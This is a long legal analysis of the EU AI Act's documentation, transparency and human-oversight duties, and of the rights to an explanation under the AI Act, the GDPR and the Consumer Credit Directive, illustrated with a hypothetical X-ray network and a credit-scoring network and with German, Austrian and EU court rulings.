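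### Systems already on the market

The dates in the table come from the July 2026 amendment, which postponed the original dates by sixteen months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I. Many existing systems will not have to comply even then, because under Article 111(2) the Act applies to high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment replaced the cut-off of 2 August 2026 that still appears in the Commission's draft.

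The rule protects a whole model of a product as well as the copies already in use. The European Union explains in recital 39 that one lawful sale before the deadline is enough. If the company sold its X-ray network to a single hospital in July 2028, it could go on selling identical copies in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. This may include systems for public hospitals, if the hospital counts as a public authority.

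It is not clear what makes a design change significant. For credit models that also feed into capital calculations, the European Commission refers banks to existing financial rules on material model changes. Those rules may not settle whether retraining a network each year on newer loans counts as a significant change, since retraining could alter every weight while leaving the inputs and layers unchanged.

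The rule also gives banks an incentive to keep old networks unchanged. If the bank replaced its black-box network with a newly trained interpretable model in 2028, it would take on duties that it could have avoided by keeping the old network.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX of the Act. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where that article sets another date. The amended text postpones "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3", apart from Article 6(5), and sets no other date for Article 86. On a plain reading, people have had this right since 2 August 2026.

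But the right applies to decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2) makes those systems high-risk. Article 6(2) is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it does not apply until 2 December 2027. If no system is legally high-risk under Annex III before then, nobody can use the right yet.

There is a fair case for the earlier date. Parliament and Council rewrote Article 113 in detail and could have delayed Article 86 too. They justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities, but a bank can tell an applicant why it refused her without either. Anyone can also look up the uses listed in Annex III, whether or not Article 6 applies yet. White & Case also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, though its example of a duty that still applies is transparency under Article 50.

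The case for the later date is stronger. The exemption in Article 6(3) is in the same postponed section. If Article 86 applied before that exemption did, a tool that only translates benefit applications could count as high-risk now and stop being high-risk in December 2027. Deployers would also have to explain outputs before Article 13 required providers to tell them how to interpret those outputs.

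Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. It limits how far the whole Act applies to existing high-risk systems, for deployers as well as providers, and makes an express exception only for the prohibited practices in Article 5. Read literally, it therefore exempts Annex III systems put into service before December 2027, including all those now in use, from Article 86, unless they belong to public authorities or are significantly redesigned after that date.

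One objection to the literal reading is that it would also remove the duty to tell people that an existing high-risk chatbot is an AI system, which Parliament and Council can hardly have intended. Recital 39 is mostly about providers' requirements and certification, so a court might limit the exemption for existing systems to the duties in Chapter III. The question will still matter after the delay ends, because if the literal reading is right, the bank could keep its present network unchanged after 2027 and still owe refused applicants no explanation under Article 86.

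Neither reading is safe enough for a bank to rely on without legal advice. Preparing explanations now is the cautious course, and much of the work will be necessary anyway because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive impose their own duties.

### The attempt to move medical devices

Annex I has two sections. Products under the laws in Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own rules.

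In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of the Medical Device Regulation. So far the European Union has moved only machinery, in the July 2026 amendment, and the proposed revision had not become law at that point. The revision would also change Rule 11 and put some software in lower classes. Diagnostic software that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body and would leave the product route.

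The amendment does offer medical device companies a smaller concession. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties, including those in Article 13, where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions for use, but it has no rule specifically on interpreting a neural network's output. The Commission would therefore find it harder to justify limiting Article 13 than, for example, the duties on risk management, which the device rules already cover in detail.

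## Writing the technical file and the instructions for use

The X-ray network and the credit network are both high-risk. The device company and the bank must each write two documents, unless the rule for existing systems exempts them. The bank's deadline is December 2027 and the company's is August 2028. The technical documentation, or technical file, shows inspectors that the system meets the Act's requirements. The instructions for use explain to the deployer how to use the system. The bank needs both documents, even though its only deployer is its own lending department.

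### The technical file

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the technical file before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents of the technical file. Much of it is routine engineering documentation, such as version numbers, hardware, the origin of the training data and signed test reports, but a few entries directly concern explanation.

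The file must describe the system's "general logic" and "the relevance of the different parameters". The second requirement is more workable if it means that the provider must identify the inputs and settings that matter most. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means weights, and nobody can state the relevance of eight million weights. The bank could rank its 40 inputs by how far each one moved the estimates across last year's applications, which is a global explanation. Ranking a million pixels would be useless, so the device company might instead report how the pneumonia score changes when it swaps the side markers or edits out a pacemaker.

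The provider must also record the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. If the bank tried a points table and rejected it as less accurate, it should give its reasons in the file. An inspector can then ask whether the gain in accuracy justified giving up a readable rule.

The technical file must also include an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. The provider may conclude that deployers need none, but it should write down why. The file also contains the instructions for use, so an inspector can compare them with the provider's test results. If the tests show that the network misses more collapsed lungs on bedside images, the inspector can check whether the instructions mention it.

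### Instructions that let a deployer interpret the output

Article 13(1) is a duty about design. In the amended text published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to make sense of its output and put it to proper use. Article 13(2) adds that the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents, and these are the ones that matter most for interpretation:

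| Required content | X-ray network | Credit network |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Reorders the reading list; a radiologist reads every image | Estimates the chance of default within a year on a personal loan |
| Accuracy, and what could change it | Miss rate for each finding on the three scanners tested; no bedside images | Predicted and actual defaults; no data from a recession |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Results by age and sex, and for patients with pacemakers | Results by age and sex |
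| Input specifications, when appropriate | Adult chest X-rays, patient standing | Definition of each of the 40 inputs; what to do if one is missing |
| How to interpret the output, where applicable | What a score above the threshold means | What an estimate of 14 per cent means |
| Oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | The coloured area and its limits | A way to rerun the estimate with corrected facts |

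A radiologist cannot always judge from accuracy figures alone how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose the network flags 95 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other images. In a clinic where 1 per cent of patients have a collapsed lung, only about 16 per cent of the flags are correct. In a trauma unit where 10 per cent have one, about 68 per cent are correct. The instructions should therefore give the percentage of flags that are correct for several kinds of department, since a coloured area on the image would not show this.

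### Features for human oversight

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider can build in the necessary features or specify measures for the deployer to take. For the X-ray network, the company might add one button that hides the coloured area and another that returns the reading list to order of arrival.

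The power to override an output does little good if the overseer has no grounds for using it. For example, the miniature credit network estimates a 7 per cent risk for an applicant who uses half her card limit and has one missed payment, so her application goes to a loan officer. She shows that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. The officer cannot tell from the 7 per cent or the network's accuracy record how much that payment raised the estimate. If the software lets him remove it and run the network again, the estimate drops to 1.6 per cent and he can approve the loan. This is a very simple post-hoc explanation, and it has perfect fidelity for the question of what the estimate would be without the missed payment, because the network itself calculates the answer.

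Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of over-reliance, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of writing this psychological concept into law. Awareness is easy to document but may change nothing. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests will probably range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could include whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much, which one training slide would satisfy. An experiment could mix wrongly scored X-rays into a practice list and count how many of the errors radiologists follow.

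### What the deployer must do in return

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the corresponding duties of deployers. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people support. A trainee radiologist who is not allowed to change the reading order lacks that authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, deployers must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. A bank meets the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

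Because deployers have to follow the instructions, the provider partly decides what the law requires of them. If the provider writes that a radiologist must read every image, a hospital that leaves low-scoring images unread breaks Article 26. Article 9 limits how far the provider can use warnings in the instructions to deal with known faults. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must consider what training it can expect deployers to have. If the provider finds that the network relies on side markers, it should try cropping them out and retraining before it asks radiologists to watch for the problem.

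Before the bank first uses the credit network, Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how staff carry out the oversight that the instructions call for.

### Does Article 13 require an explanation method?

Providing performance figures, stated limits and confidence values would cost the company much less than providing a reliable post-hoc explanation method. The main dispute about Article 13 is whether they are enough.

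Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that they generally are. On this view, information about a system's capabilities and limitations can also satisfy the duty to make its outputs interpretable. The instructions could build on model cards, short standard summaries of what a model is for and how well it performs, with added detail on how the surrounding software processes its results. Schnurr would call for interpretable models or post-hoc methods only where analysis of a particular field shows a need for them. (The think tank CERRE published the paper as part of a project with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, but says they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

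The wording supports this reading well. The instructions must cover a system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". That qualifier would be odd if every high-risk system had to have this ability. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers should take into account.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, take the stricter view that rules of this kind implicitly require explanation methods. The Act's text offers some support for this view too. The phrase "where applicable" limits what goes into the instructions, but the design duty in Article 13(1) has no such qualifier. Under Recital 72, deployers should also be able to "understand how the AI system works", as well as its strengths and limitations. A radiologist can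 learn from a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 how often the network fails, but not how it works.

The recital supports the strict reading less in its passage on the instructions for use. There it lists characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance, much as Schnurr does. A recital can also only guide how an article is interpreted, and cannot itself create a duty.

Article 13(1) ties "sufficiently transparent" to the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. Those include the deployer's oversight duties in Article 26, but not Article 86, on explanations for affected persons, which is in a different chapter. Read strictly, Article 13(1) therefore obliges a company that sells credit scores to give a bank's staff what they need to oversee the scores, but not what the bank needs to explain a refusal to an applicant. Recital 72 is broader, because it refers to helping deployers meet their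 obligations under the whole Regulation. A bank that buys its scores should have the contract state whether the seller must also provide the information needed to explain refusals.

Even on the strict reading, not every explanation method would be enough. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on aspects of fidelity, stability and complexity. LIME scored 1 for stability and 2 for identifying the inputs that mattered. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, scored 4 and 5 on the same two measures, but the 5 applies to exact calculations, and the common approximations can be less faithful. The researchers reached these ratings by revising ChatGPT's first estimates, using their own judgement of published studies, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

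The lenient reading, that not every high-risk system needs an explanation method, is the better one. Whether performance figures are enough for a given system depends on what the overseer has to do with the output. A radiologist who reads every image can probably use the X-ray network's flags appropriately with good figures and a list of known failures. The loan officer whose applicant has a missed payment recorded by mistake can't do his job without some way of seeing how that record contributed to the output.

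A provider that includes an explanation must also describe it. If its system colours part of an X-ray to explain an output, the "where applicable" condition is met, and the instructions for use must describe the colouring correctly.

### Harmonised standards still in draft

A harmonised standard could settle much of this in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are developing standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. Günther and colleagues explain that following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Standards are voluntary, and *Standard Setting* points out that providers may rely on their own interpretation of the law. Providers who do so have more to write, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of how they met the requirements without a harmonised standard.

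In December 2025, a single draft standard covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency. The committee has since split these subjects into three drafts. The one on logging went out for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-2, now covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes its requirements and guidance as not specific to any sector. The standard is therefore unlikely to specify what an X-ray viewer should display, and Schnurr's field-by-field guidance would still be needed.

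The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, is further along. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on support for interpreting outputs, interpretation tools and training material for overseers. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 mentions. None of the headings names a particular explanation method. The bank has a year left before its deadline and should be ready to defend its choices using only the text of the Act.

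### One file for a medical device

The device company already has to write a technical file under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single set of documentation that covers both laws, and Article 8(2) lets the company fit its AI testing and reporting into its existing procedures.

The device file overlaps with much of Annex IV. It already describes the product, its design, its risks and its software tests, and it includes a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The company can expand those parts, but it will probably need new sections on where the training images came from, how doctors labelled them, what measures help radiologists interpret the scores, and whether the network performs worse for some groups of patients. The risk analysis also has to cover risks to fundamental rights, because the AI Act protects these as well as health and safety.

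The Medical Device Regulation doesn't require instructions for use for class I and IIa devices that people can use safely without them. The AI Act has no such exception, so a class IIa neural network that reads X-rays needs instructions even if its interface looks simple.

In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how the two laws apply together. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendment, so the company should check anything it takes from it against the current text. The bank has no product law to combine with the AI Act, but it keeps its technical file with the records that financial services law already requires.

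### Explanation Cards

Instructions for use describe a system in general, but a radiologist or loan officer has to interpret individual outputs. They may infer more from an explanation shown beside an output than it supports. Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards to address this. Each card accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions the reader can and can't draw from it. The provider has to work out those conclusions beforehand, so the reader doesn't need to know how the explanation method works.

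Their loan example uses old German credit data. The card tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit at least 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any higher amount, as long as she doesn't open a current account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result.

A card for the miniature credit network would work in the same way. The refused applicant, with one missed payment, would get her loan if she cut her credit card use from 90 per cent of the limit to 32 per cent or less. But if she missed a second payment, the bank would not approve her automatically even if she stopped using her credit card altogether. Without this explanation, she might save for months and never learn that one more late payment had ruled out automatic approval.

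Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation of this kind gives no reliable information about a complex model unless it holds over some range of surrounding cases. The card states that range, which may be too small to be useful. Their loan model was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions from which such ranges are easy to read. Finding them for the bank's 400-unit network would take much more work.

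The other example is a card for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. SHAP splits the gap between one prediction and the average prediction into a number for each input:

prediction = average + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d

where *d* is the number of inputs. For a patient aged 43, the number for age is −0.22. If the numbers for older patients are higher, a doctor will naturally conclude that the model would rate this patient as riskier if he were older. For another patient, the researchers found the opposite. The numbers for age rose among similar patients, but when they raised only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the numbers for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise.

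The card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as it appears, but if they are far apart, the plot does not show how the prediction depends on age.

If the other inputs account for a variance of at most ε in each SHAP number among similar cases, a sum of separate curves, one for each input, matches the model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. With the bank's 40 inputs, *d*² is 1,600. To guarantee a typical error of one percentage point, the bank would need each SHAP number to vary by no more than about 0.025 points among similar cases. The real error may be far below this limit, and the bank can measure it directly.

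Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers meet Article 13, but they leave it to future studies to find out whether readers understand them. The heart disease card, with its bands and plots, asks a lot of a busy doctor. They also designed the cards for tables of data, so a card for an X-ray has to rely on test results in place of their mathematical guarantees. The device company's entry might read as follows, with invented figures:

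> The coloured area marks the part of the image that, by our estimate, raised the score most. It does not outline the disease or show whether the network responded to lung tissue, a rib or a tube in the same place. Areas without colour may still be abnormal, so read the whole image in every case. We compared 500 pairs of X-rays, each pair taken from one patient within an hour, and the two coloured areas overlapped by more than half in 410 pairs. Ignore the colour if it moves to a different part of the chest on a repeat image. Ignore both the colour and the score if the image comes from a bedside machine or an unlisted scanner, or if the patient is under 18. Also ignore both, and send us the image number, if the colour lies mainly over a side marker, the edge of the image, a chest drain or a pacemaker.

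The company needs evidence in the technical file for each of these statements. If its tests showed that the coloured area often failed to mark what had raised the score, the company should remove the colour rather than just describe it more cautiously. The request for image numbers gives the hospital a simple way to report problems. Schnurr recommends that providers use such reports to update the instructions for every deployer, so a fault that one radiologist notices can lead to a warning for all the hospitals.

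## What a refused borrower, an insured person or a patient can ask to be told

The technical file goes to inspectors and the instructions for use go to the deployer, but a refused loan applicant receives neither. To find out why the bank turned her down, she has to use three rights from laws the EU passed for different purposes.

The GDPR has its own term, controller, for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the credit network, the controller is the bank.

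| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | Deployer | Controller that made the automated decision, sometimes a credit agency | Lender |
| What triggers it | A decision that uses the output of an Annex III system and has a serious effect the person considers harmful | A decision with a serious effect and no real human involvement | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
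| What it must contain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the controller actually used the person's data to reach the result | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| What else the person can demand | Nothing | Usually human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision | A hearing and a review |
| Start date | Disputed, probably 2 December 2027 | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 |

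A person's rights depend largely on whether a human took part in the decision. The bank automatically refused the applicant scored at 14 per cent, so she can use both the GDPR and the Directive. If a loan officer refuses an applicant scored at 7 per cent, that applicant can use the Directive but probably not the GDPR. If a health insurer's underwriter looks at an AI risk score and then raises a customer's premium, the customer may be able to use only Article 86. A patient whose X-ray the network scored too low can usually use none of the three.

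### Article 86 and the notice that comes first

Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision. In the text published by the European Commission, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. Recital 171 is narrower, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant at 7 per cent because she has just lost her job. Her application reached him because of the network's estimate, so the article arguably applies, but the recital suggests otherwise.

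The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because of this wording, a woman who suspects that the credit network gives lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom are women, can ask for an explanation that might reveal discrimination without first having to prove it.

The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the refused applicant, the network's role was decisive, because the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent. The main elements would include her missed payment and her card use. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply and doesn't mention how the network combined the facts. A bank might therefore only list the factors, but the list would hardly be "clear and meaningful" if it didn't show which ones counted against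 her.

Article 86 of the AI Act is hard to apply to scores bought from an outside agency. It entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision is "taken by the deployer". If a credit agency runs the network and sells the bank only a number, the agency uses the system but the bank takes the decision. The bank could deny being a deployer, and the agency could deny having made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in 2023 and might do the same here.

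People can ask for an explanation only if they know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to such a system. The bank must tell all applicants, including those it approves. Recital 93 adds that the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The bank could include this in two sentences on its application form. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

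### How the GDPR came to require an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

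Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a long disagreement among scholars over whether the GDPR gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information. It cites an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which required only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Such a weight would be misleading for the miniature credit network, where higher card use raises some estimates and lowers others.

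The first major ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the data it had used and their weightings, which it said were trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

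In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the woman who was refused a loan would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and the credit agency, which did know, would have had no duty to tell her.

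The ruling could also affect a bank that uses its own network. If its loan officers almost always follow the network's estimates, a refused applicant could argue that the decision was automated, even if an officer signed the letter. European data protection authorities had already said in their 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22.

### Why a formula is not enough

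The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so its answer could not explain the refusal.

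An Austrian court ordered the agency to provide meaningful information, but the agency gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that CK had already received enough. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert. He concluded that she needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to provide a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its explanation.

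The Court of Justice read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated decision-making mechanism works and what result it produced. It reasoned that people cannot effectively use their Article 22 right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

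Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, so the bank could not answer the refused applicant by printing the network's equations or the calculations that led to 14 per cent. The Court of Justice also ruled out the excuse that a system is too complex to explain.

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the miniature example, the refused applicant's estimate would have been 2.4 per cent without the missed payment, and the bank would have approved her loan automatically. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such information "could in particular be appropriate". A national court can therefore accept a counterfactual explanation but does not have to.

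The words "actually applied" come close to making fidelity a legal requirement. If the bank explained a refusal with a surrogate that followed a different rule from the network, it would be describing principles it had not applied. The ruling does not specify how accurate an explanation must be, but it does require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the assessment it sent the phone company differed from the result it gave CK.

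### Trade secrets

Lenders and credit agencies used to have strong grounds for withholding their methods. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the score formula, the weightings and the choice of comparison groups were trade secrets, and that protecting them took priority over the individual's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice replaced this general priority with a decision in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A trade secret can limit an explanation but cannot justify refusing all information. The Court also held that an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise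 a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

Explaining a refusal should cause few problems for a bank that uses a neural network. The bank most wants to protect the network's weights, which the applicant doesn't need and couldn't use. Telling her how much one missed payment mattered would reveal very little about them. A lender that uses a points table would reveal more, because its explanation consists of the points themselves, and a few dozen refused applicants could piece together most of the table. The more transparent model may therefore be harder to protect under trade secret law.

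### The German and Austrian courts

In April 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth applied these principles when it ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had weighted the data behind a claimant's score. Other German courts required claimants to prove more first.

Even an ordinary request for data can take years to resolve. According to gesetzefinden.at (2026), a man in Austria asked an organisation in April 2021 for the data it held on him, and complained to the data protection authority that July. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside a lower court's ruling after the organisation appealed.

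On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023, SCHUFA had sent the claimant a letter with a table of the scores about him that it had given its customers over the previous year. The probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in scores sent to the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain the variation in the letter.

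The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the criteria that most influenced the score, and to explain how informative the score was. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent the case back. Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA therefore doesn't have to provide any further information for now. However, the Federal Court's reasoning is more helpful to claimants than its decision.

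The Federal Court of Justice accepted that calculating the score was an automated decision, but limited the right to an explanation to people whom the score had significantly affected. Someone must have relied decisively on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with them. SCHUFA says it calculates its "base score" only for the person's own information and never sends it to third parties. If so, nobody can demand an explanation of that score under this rule.

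The claimant must prove that the score affected him, but he can't see how a bank reaches its decisions, so the court made the proof easier. He has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one linked to it, made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Pfitzer lists six higher regional courts that had set stricter standards. SCHUFA can't rebut the presumption just by pointing out that banks must assess creditworthiness themselves, because this duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

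If the claimant has the right, the 2023 letter was not enough. It listed kinds of data, such as earlier payment problems and length of credit history, with grades from "++" to "–". SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the grades, how it weighted the kinds of data, and why the scores for the same bank differed so widely. It could not refuse by referring to trade secrets in general terms. But the court held that the GDPR gives no right to be told how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

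That last limit matters to the affected person because SCHUFA might correctly explain that a recent change of address lowered their score, without having to show that people who move house default more often.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people get a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She thinks this turns a right to control one's data into a way to limit damage afterwards. Her objection has force, because someone about to apply for a mortgage has good reason to check their score beforehand. But the wording of the GDPR makes the court's reading hard to avoid. Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions under Article 22, which must affect the person significantly. The words "at least in those cases" in the same provision allow controllers to explain more and give claimants an argument for a wider duty,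 though not a strong one. People can still ask for the data itself at any time and have errors corrected.

The rulings concern the law before 20 November 2026 and SCHUFA's old scoring model. taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reports that a new model will completely replace the old one by the end of 2028. The presumption will probably still apply after that, because it concerns how claimants can prove their case under the GDPR and doesn't depend on how SCHUFA calculates a score.

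### A lower threshold for consumer loans

Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant has the right to an explanation if the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, regardless of who or what made the decision. The applicant at 7 per cent whose case went to a loan officer therefore has this right, however carefully the officer considered her application. Górski considers the directive's test much clearer than the GDPR's.

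Under Article 18(8), an applicant who receives a loan can also ask how the bank assessed her. This answers part of Hubrig's objection, but the objection still applies to phone contracts and tenancies because the Directive covers only credit.

The lender must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. This duty applies even if the lender bought the score from an agency, so it needs a contract that obliges the agency to supply the reasons. The consumer can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must tell her promptly, disclose any automated processing and explain how to contest the result.

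The Directive doesn't define "logic". Górski points out that it could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to the complete mathematics. Since the GDPR uses almost the same words, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the best guide, and it rules out both extremes. The Directive also mentions "risks", which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR does not. For the credit network, this might require the bank to say that the estimate comes from loans made in years of steady growth, or that the network is less reliable for applicants with a short credit history.

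The Directive takes effect through national legislation, so a consumer generally cannot enforce Article 18 directly against a private bank if their country has not put it into its own law. The Directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

### Does Article 86 still matter for lending?

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies "only to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Directive covers the subject. On the effect of Article 86(3), he cites a 2025 article by Žiga Škorjanc, which examines the right to an explanation of a credit score under all three laws.

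For an ordinary personal loan, Górski is largely right. The Directive has a lower threshold than Article 86, requires at least as much detail and adds a review, so Article 86 adds little. It might still cover reasons for a refusal that were not part of the creditworthiness assessment, such as a bank's limit on the number of loans per customer.

As a general statement about credit scoring, however, the conclusion goes too far. The credit entry in Annex III is wider than the Consumer Credit Directive, which leaves out three groups of borrowers:

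- people who apply for a mortgage, whose lender must disclose a refusal and any automated processing under a separate directive, but does not owe them an explanation of the assessment;
- people who apply for most other loans above €100,000;
- sole traders who borrow for their business, and who are not consumers for that purpose.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, these people generally have no right to an explanation under the GDPR either. Article 86 would then be their only right to one under EU law, and the loans are often much larger than those the Directive covers.

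It is less clear whether Article 86 applies when a country has failed to implement the Directive. A bank could argue that it does not, because EU law still provides the right, even though the applicant cannot enforce the Directive against the bank. She could reasonably reply, relying on the words "to the extent", that EU law does not provide her with a right she cannot use. Article 86 binds the bank without national legislation.

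### Insurance customers

The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't help someone who applies for health insurance. If the insurer's network sets the premium with no real human involvement, she may be able to rely on the GDPR. Because the network processes health data, Article 22(4) then also requires her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If an underwriter reviews the network's risk score and makes the decision, the GDPR right normally doesn't apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act still does, since health insurance pricing is listed in Annex III.

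The right to see one's personal data may not reveal how an insurance premium was set. Loschelder (2026) reports a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on a customer who asked his insurer for information about its tariffs. The court held that information is not personal data merely because it affects the customer's contract, and it sent the case back for a decision on whether the information could identify him. An average increase in medical costs across 200,000 customers may raise his premium, but it is not information about him. He would need Article 86 of the AI Act to learn what part such figures played in an AI-based decision, and that article does not help him if the insurer calculated the increase without AI.

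### Why patients have weaker rights

The X-ray network is high-risk as a medical device, so Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III, does not apply to it. If a public health service uses AI to decide which women are eligible for a mammogram, a woman who is refused one can demand an explanation. She has no such right under Article 86 if she is invited and a different network fails to flag a tumour on her mammogram. Article 26(11) does not require the hospital to tell her that it used AI, either.

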